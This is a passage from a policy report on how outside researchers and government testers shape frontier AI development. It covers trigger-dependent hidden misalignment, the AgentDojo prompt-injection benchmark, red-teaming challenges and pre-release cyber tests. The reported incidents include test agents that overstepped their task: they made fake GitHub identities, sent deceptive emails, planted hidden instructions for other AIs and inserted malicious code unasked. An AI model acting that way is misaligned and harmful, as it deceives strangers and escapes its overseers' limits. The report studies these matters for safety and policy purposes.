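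Dubiński and colleagues in Warsaw found that the repairs can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless chat. The model then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the figures were about 2 and 43 percent.

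They got a similar result with recipes. A fifth of the training examples were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary food. The resulting model seemed harmless unless a user mentioned the sea. It gave safe suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These experiments weaken OpenAI's claim that a small amount of further training can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 examples when the question resembled the original training. Similarly, a model inoculated against some bad behaviour could show it again when a prompt looked like the inoculation sentence, even if the prompt meant the opposite.

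It is uncertain how far this applies to Claude. The hidden misalignment was weaker when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features. Dubiński and colleagues also worked only with fixed examples. Anthropic had already noticed a version of the problem in the model that behaved well in conversation and badly when programming.

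Developers can apply this finding by testing a model with prompts that resemble its training data as well as with standard questions. Such tests cost little compared with training, so whether developers change how they report them would be a fair sign of the paper's effect.

### AgentDojo and the route through testing

Outsiders can also affect training by writing a test that developers want to do well on. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich in Switzerland released in 2024, tests the security of AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email or a bank account for someone. It has to read text written by strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it. This attack, called prompt injection, succeeds if the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's.

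*AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security test pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal in a simulated bank, travel service, office or Slack workspace. Software then checks what the agent did, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers can also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, which is important because an agent that refused to do anything would be secure but useless.

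Other researchers have adopted it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers, through a commercial service that resells access to models. *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a defence in which a second model checks each action before the agent carries it out. So a university in a country without a frontier developer has produced a common measure for a serious security problem, and anyone who can pay for access to a model can apply it. But a score that an outside team publishes doesn't show whether the developer trained its model differently as a result.

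A good score on AgentDojo could also be misleading. *AgentDojo* described its attacks as relatively simple, and a developer could train a model to resist those attacks but leave it vulnerable to others. *StepGuard* therefore also used a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks.

The evidence that developers use outside tests is better in biology. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on virology questions written by SecureBio, an American nonprofit. The leading labs share these questions through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio had found that human experts scored 22.1 percent on average, and Anthropic adopted that figure as its warning threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7 percent. Anthropic considered this result, among many others, when it decided how strictly to protect the model against misuse at release. The system card does not show that the result changed how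 the model was trained.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

People who use AI in Thai or Malay need developers to fix problems that appear only in those languages. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise to find such problems with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) counts it among the three largest public exercises of its kind.

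IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how participants tested four models for cultural stereotypes: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a regional model from AI Singapore. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, tested the models in Singapore. In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online. The organisers hid the models' names and asked participants to write as ordinary users, in English and in a regional language.

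Trained reviewers accepted 1,335 examples of bias from the November event and 1,887 from the online one. In November, 86 percent of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province had the prettiest people, worked especially well. Gender bias was the most common kind, at 26 percent.

About 69 percent of the November examples came from prompts in regional languages. IMDA thinks this suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' own language skills also affected the result. The totals do not measure how often the models are biased in normal use, because participants earned points for finding bias. They also cannot be used to rank the models reliably, because each country tested only three of the four.

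IMDA's summary does not list retraining by any of the four developers among the results or next steps. IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks, automate more of the testing and encourage other countries to repeat the exercise. The report came out only about two months after the online event, which would have been early for a developer to announce a new version. AI Singapore was the most likely to act, because it both helped run the challenge and built one of the models, but its model, SEA-LION, is small, based on Google's Gemma and far from the frontier.

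A second challenge followed in 2026. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* (2026) reports that it brought together more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, with observers from the Network, which has run its own multilingual tests. This time participants tried to make AI applications leak private data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA officials said that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch to another language or to slang. The two events tested different things, so they can't show whether any model improved in between. To find out, IMDA would have to rerun the 2024 prompts on the same developers' newer models and compare the results with those for unpublished prompts.

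The first challenge produced the kind of cooperation that supporters of Singapore as a broker hope for. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was a partner, an American nonprofit helped run it on American models, and the companies had agreed to take part. The challenge dealt with stereotypes, though, which are much easier to cooperate on than weapons or hacking.

### Public grants for alignment research

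Governments can also try to influence training by funding research that developers might later use. The largest example here is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

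UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and chose 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners come from only eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* adds that recipients can get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and advice from the institute's researchers. This support addresses a common complaint among academics, who often have ideas about training but can't afford to test them on a large model.

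UK AISI highlights three of the projects, all in North America. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford physicists are developing a training method with more predictable results. The Stanford project is the closest to developers' everyday work, and if the method worked on large models, a company could adopt it without government involvement.

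The three examples also show that Britain's funding gives it a say in which problems a large group of scientists study. The companies that might use the answers help pay for the research. Britain doesn't gain a national lead in the research, since much of the work takes place elsewhere.

A company that helps to fund a project is more likely to read the results. It is also more likely to favour research that suits its plans, although UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. Continuity is a harder problem. In February UK AISI promised to open another funding round in the summer, but by August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and pointed researchers to other grants. Most of the 60 projects had barely begun by then, so it is too early to expect changes in anyone's training.

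### Would the labs have found it themselves?

Another possible explanation is that frontier developers would have made the same discoveries without outside help. The history of inoculation prompting strongly supports this, because Anthropic was using the method before outsiders published it, and Anthropic staff co-wrote one of the two papers.

Emergent misalignment gives less support to the view that the labs would have made these discoveries on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic fine-tune models constantly, yet Betley's team was the first to describe the effect, and OpenAI's researchers called it surprising. Anthropic might still have found it while studying reward hacking. But Anthropic used the team's name for the effect in its paper, and OpenAI used the team's questions in its own, which suggests that the discovery saved both companies at least some time.

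The other rival explanation is that developers adopt outside research only when it improves the product. Inoculation prompting is easy to adopt because it needs no new data and no change to the goal of training, and Wichers and colleagues found that models kept most of their useful skills. Customers also dislike code that passes its tests and does nothing else. Better resistance to prompt injection would similarly help a company sell agents to banks. In these cases safety also serves profit, which fits Leicht's view as well as the view that expertise brings influence.

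To fix safeguards in Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese, by contrast, a developer would need testers and reviewers for each language, and might gain few paying customers for the expense. If Anthropic or Meta had reported retraining a model after the Singapore challenge, that would have been much better evidence of influence than anything in the history of inoculation. Government institutes that test a model before its release may have a better chance of getting an expensive fix made, because they can report a flaw while the developer still has time to repair it.

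## Which governments can test models before release?

Outsiders have their best chance of getting a flaw fixed while a developer is still preparing a model for release. The American and British governments regularly test frontier models at that stage. Both need the developers' consent, and in September 2026 it emerged that the British testers also needed the American government's.

### How pre-release access works

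Pre-release access began with voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum that lets the institute, now US CAISI, receive major new models before and after their public release. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, and that the office running the tests has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. UK AISI has similar arrangements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could give UK AISI a right to see a model.

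A tester who used only the public version of a model would learn little about its full abilities, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. To measure what a model could do if misused, testers need a version without these safeguards. They also attack the protected version to test the safeguards, and they find more weaknesses if they can see how it works.

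OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. These versions comply with requests that the public versions would refuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. A developer can also share its own test results or details of the training data. Each disclosure helps testers interpret their results, but increases the risk that trade secrets leak to competitors or hostile states.

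According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), UK AISI received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and tested it for dangerous tendencies, such as attempts at self-preservation. It varied the details of each simulated situation to see which ones affected the model's behaviour. The testers used Anthropic's online interface, with settings that prevent the company from storing the content. They then gave Anthropic a summary of their first findings so that its staff could try to reproduce them on both the snapshot and the final version. Checking the final version is necessary because a developer may keep training a model after the testers have seen it.

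Some outside testers get less than a week with a model before release, others get more than 20 working days, and many get no access until the model is on sale. With more time, testers can design new tests for a particular model and repeat those that went wrong, but the developer may have to delay its product. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that officials could have a model for up to 30 days under the Trump administration's voluntary framework.

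The developer still decides when to release the model, whatever UK AISI finds. The US government formally has no veto either, but its requests have more influence. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and said publicly that it was acting at the government's request.

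### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's best-known test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

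The second kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model attacks from start to finish. The range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

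The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A newer version later solved that range too, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

The ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it network access and told it to attack. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

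On 15 April, UK ministers cited the result in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned company leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. An institute without early access could not have supplied independent evidence so soon after the announcement.

### The August report on unsanctioned actions

In July, one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests went wrong. The institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. It reported that in ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute published its account on 4 August, so Schwab and colleagues appear to be slightly early in dating the disclosure to July.

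Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they also sent deceptive emails and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. In the most serious case, a maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American.

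UK AISI had connected the agents to the internet to let them download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol. The task named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone. But nobody had told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and OpenAI notes that UK AISI considers this a possible cause.

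The 19 actions are some evidence that a capable agent may deceive strangers to finish a task when its instructions leave a gap. They are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because they came from a few connected behaviours. The incident gave developers and governments a reason to ask how safely UK AISI handles the models it receives. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and helped GitHub remove what the agents had left behind. On 1 October it published an update on changes to its test security and the remaining work.

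### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published one set of findings on 28 September. In simulations, the testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a piece of software to reach everyone who uses it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model invented identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects in 29.2 percent of the simulations, although nobody had asked it to attack them. According to UK AISI, earlier OpenAI models had done so less often.

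In December the institute published the results of a harder test, on a range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately left no route into this network, so a model had to discover one. The network had three separately managed parts and automatic protection on its computers, which addressed some criticisms of the earlier ranges. The models had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research department.

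GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said his staff had expected the range to last much longer, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports.

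This range also had weaknesses. Nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, the testers had turned off one of the main protections in Windows, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British business networks without human help, and it told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

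### What developers changed after the tests

These cyber tests mainly helped people defend themselves against the models. The clearest evidence that a developer changed a product comes from the 2025 tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers.

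The American institute also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some conditions, they could let an attacker take control of a user's session or impersonate the user. When the testers combined ordinary hacking with instructions that hijacked the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

Both cases reach the third step from finding to influence, where a developer changes what it does. They also provide better evidence than the history of inoculation prompting on the fourth step, whether the change would have happened anyway. OpenAI had its own testers and strong reason to look for vulnerabilities before the launch, yet outsiders found some that those testers had missed. OpenAI might have found them later, perhaps after a criminal had already done so.

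Most of the repairs probably cost little compared with training a model, and a company that sells an AI agent wants to stop strangers from hijacking it. Retraining a classifier takes more work, but it doesn't require the company to give up a capability or delay a product by months. So the cases show that UK AISI can get safeguards repaired when OpenAI also wants to repair them.

The institute's effect on later models is harder to identify. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It cites internal and external testing as evidence of the improvement. OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier tests, so a weakness found once can influence later versions. But these statements do not separate UK AISI's findings from those of OpenAI's staff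 and other testers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. That count shows that the testers are skilled, but measuring their influence would also require knowing how many of the flaws the developer had missed, how many it fixed, and whether the fixes held when the testers tried again.

### The June restrictions and the loss of access

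The American government showed in June that it could get safeguards changed by other means. It imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led the company to suspend both models for everyone. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, one peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

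The US government's stated concern was a jailbreak. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic described it as potential and narrow but tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, and the government then lifted the restrictions. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. This access let the institute study the risks in advance, but it gave Britain no say over whether people there could keep using the models.

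The episode worried some American politicians too. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to models. They wanted Congress to pass a law governing the evaluation of frontier models, so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

A few weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let UK AISI test the model, although similar American organisations had received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

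ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that de Zoete wrote that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, confirming that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter makes it unlikely that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its August report on Mythos 5, since the company had excluded every foreign tester.

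Byrne had also been pressing the institute for information. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. Voluntary access depends on confidential dealings between officials and companies, so Parliament can have trouble finding out how well they are working.

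### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

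No one confirmed it on the record. The two companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either news organisation. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1. This shows that the government had a part in deciding who got the model, but not whether it had told Anthropic to exclude the British.

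The testing of GPT-6 Astra also appears to conflict with the official's account of the policy. The British Cabinet Office said at the start of September that UK AISI had tested the model before release, around the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was praising the American review. Perhaps the American testers had finished before OpenAI gave the model to the British. Otherwise, the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

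Even a rule that merely let American testers go first could have left UK AISI with very little time. If US officials took their full 30 days and the company released the model the following week, UK AISI would have a few days for work that can take a month. The company would also have little time to fix any problems the institute found.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the hold, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

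The first on-the-record statement came the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. Gemini belongs to Google, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his only example did not show that the hold had ended. He was also cautious about the future, saying that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

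Better evidence came on 1 December with the Zero Energy results. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November. So after the dispute, at least one of the two companies had given the institute early access to a new model. It is less clear from the public record whether Anthropic had too, because Narayan did not say which of its models, if any, the institute had received.

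On 24 October the government also announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. More staff and computing power will help the institute test any model it receives, but they cannot by themselves persuade Washington to let it have one.

### What other governments can test

There is much less public evidence of pre-release access for other countries. Japan's institute comes closest to the British arrangement because it evaluates models by agreement with their developers, but such an agreement may cover only models already on sale. South Korea's institute has no power to demand a model.

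The developers cooperated with Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, which produced public results but tested models that were already available. The Indian audits of face and speech recognition also examined products already on the market. The institutes in Canada and Australia are better known for research than for testing new frontier models.

The EU differs from all of these because its AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. That power applies to models on the European market and does not by itself give the office access to them before release.

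According to De Zoete's letter, no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at its release. If that is right, none of these governments had it either, whatever their agreements or legal powers. Anthropic had earlier given institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, but only to use a model it had already finished.

### What won British access and what restored it

The test record supports the claim that skill helped Britain win access. Developers have given UK AISI unprotected models and details of their safeguards, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the institute found. Mint reports that De Zoete attributes the institute's access to "trusted relationships".

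Britain had advantages besides the skill of its researchers. It started early, in 2023, and is a close American ally. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. A Canadian or Kenyan institute with equally good researchers might not get the same access. To isolate the effect of skill, we would need to find a country that gained access after its testers became more skilled, while its budget and relations with Washington stayed the same.

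In September, UK AISI's skill at testing was not enough to keep its access to models. It had just tested GPT-6 Astra, and nobody had publicly faulted its results, when the White House reportedly asked for the hold. The request needed no new law and, as far as is known, no formal order. If the reports are right, the US government could interrupt the main work of the leading foreign institute by asking two companies for a hold.

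What ended the hold is less certain. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access, and that he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. A minister has an obvious interest in presenting the result as his own success. The administration was also changing its approach to AI safety at the time. Two days before the Telegraph's report, its new task force had told developers that they must report security incidents. The companies also had reasons to want British testers back, since UK AISI finds flaws for them at public expense.

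Diplomacy probably still played a part, since the reversal came quickly and concerned Britain specifically. But a government with no institute worth lobbying for would hardly have made the effort. Expertise and political ties may therefore have worked together, with the institute giving British ministers a reason to lobby and the alliance giving them contacts in Washington.

Leicht predicted in May that American agencies and companies would get the best models before allies did. The exclusion of foreign testers from Mythos 5.1 fits that prediction well. The October reversal only partly contradicts it, because no one has said that UK AISI now receives models at the same time as US CAISI. Leicht also expected the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, but there is no public sign that it asked the UK for anything in return for access.

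UK AISI could make its level of access much clearer by publishing, for each model, when it received access, which safeguards the developer removed and when the model was released. If the time between access and release shrank while US reviews lengthened, Britain would be losing access, even though ministers could truthfully say it still had some.

### Open-weight models and legal rights as a firmer basis

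A government doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Testers can examine its inner workings, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They would keep the files even if the White House later asked for their access to end. The main costs are computing power and staff, so Japan or India could do this work without first winning an American company's trust.

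Such tests come too late to affect a model's release, and they reveal frontier abilities only after a delay. AISI found that two recent open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

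The delay between closed models and comparable open-weight ones also helps explain why access to closed models is so valuable. Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, no government can recall every copy. Testing the most capable closed models can warn defenders several months before anyone can download a comparable model. A country that tested only open-weight models would build useful expertise but lose most of that warning.

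The other possible basis for testing is a legal right. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when the British government was asked in July 2025 whether it would give UK AISI statutory powers, it replied that it preferred to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators. Parliament could instead require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let UK AISI test it first. Companies could then not refuse testing because it was inconvenient, and the institute would no longer have to worry that it might lose access to the next model if it published an embarrassing result.

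A law making testing a condition of British sales would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered that model only to organisations in the US. The law would also be weak if the US government barred a company from sharing a model that Britain demanded to test. The company would probably obey the US, where it has its headquarters, and postpone the British release. British customers would then have to wait, and ministers would come under pressure to waive the test.

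Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that UK AISI depend less on early access. They want it to help British companies that test AI meet a recognised standard, and to develop ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what agents do. Other countries could use these tools whether or not an American company gave Britain its next model. But the institute would do less of the early, detailed testing that led to OpenAI's repairs in 2025, and would know less about new models when they came out.

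Combining these approaches would be safer than relying on any one of them. Open-weight models would let an institute keep its skills during a hold. A legal right to test, which the EU already has, would stop companies from refusing access for commercial reasons. Access to the most restricted models would still depend on a good relationship with Washington.

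## Do standards and laws turn research into duties for developers?

UK AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they consent. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (a risk of serious harm on a large scale) to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

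The Act leaves most details open, such as which tests to run and who should run them. Independent researchers filled in many of them in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, so that chapter is a good place to look for research that has become a duty.

### Who wrote the safety and security chapter

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission appointed them in September 2024 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them, from three of the groups, wrote the safety and security chapter.

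| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna (Austria) | Marta Ziosi, University of Oxford (UK); Alexander Zacherl, independent |
| Technical measures against risks | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila (Canada) | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center (Germany); Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge (UK) |
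| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University (US) | Anka Reuel, Stanford University (US); Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI (UK) |

None of the nine worked for a frontier developer, and only Reuel and Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, had their main posts in the United States. They served as individuals, so Bengio's role gave Canada no say over the text. Three of the vice-chairs worked in Britain, which had left the EU and had no vote on the Act.

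The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment, and the developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*) but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The chapter therefore reflects what developers would accept as well as what researchers recommended.

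Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that signatories gain a legal presumption that they comply. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act reserves this presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. The researchers' text therefore has the most force for companies that chose to sign it.

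### How outside testing became a requirement

Researchers have long argued that a developer should not be the only judge of its own model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, including by attacking them, but lets them do all the testing themselves.

The chapter goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. These evaluators also help monitor the models after release. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator but found none.

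In August 2026 the EU's AI Office began asking developers how they met this requirement. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the AI Act itself requires companies with very capable models to use outside experts. The explicit requirement, however, is in the Code. Her remark suggests that the Commission now uses the Code to interpret the Act. A company that had not signed the Code could challenge that interpretation in court.

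The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator makes research capacity legally important, because each new team qualified to test frontier models makes it harder for a signatory to claim that nobody was available. An evaluation group in Toronto or Nairobi could have this effect without any power of its own, provided it met the Code's conditions and developers knew about it.

Outside evaluators may still be less independent than the Code is meant to ensure. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers set many of the terms of a test, and that evaluators who want access to the next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving models to outside testers before the Code existed, so the requirement probably demands more of companies that had tested mainly in-house.

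A second item in the chapter, human uplift tests, has a clearer connection to a government institute. These tests compare, for instance, how well people plan a dangerous experiment with and without a model's help. Schwab and colleagues found them in only two of the 101 documents they studied: the Code, and UK AISI's 2024 account of how it evaluates models. Rajkumar, who co-wrote the chapter, had helped set up UK AISI. The British work probably influenced the European text, but OpenAI had also published its own uplift experiment in January 2024.

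### Which companies signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
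| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Have not signed | Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

The three Chinese names come from an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drop from 26 to 21 signatories matters little for frontier models, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign and are still on the list. Accexible is among those no longer listed, though the European Commission still listed it in April.

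The safety chapter, which safety researchers care about most, covers only the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the 21 signatories have no duties under it. That makes xAI's choice to sign only this chapter unusual. Because xAI declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties in those areas.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). His second complaint has some basis, because the Code requires outside testers. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but without the Code it has more room to argue about what compliance means.

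Chinese companies are a larger gap in coverage. The same law applies to any that sell models in the EU, but none has accepted the researchers' detailed version of it.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, evaluate a model itself if the answers are not good enough. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

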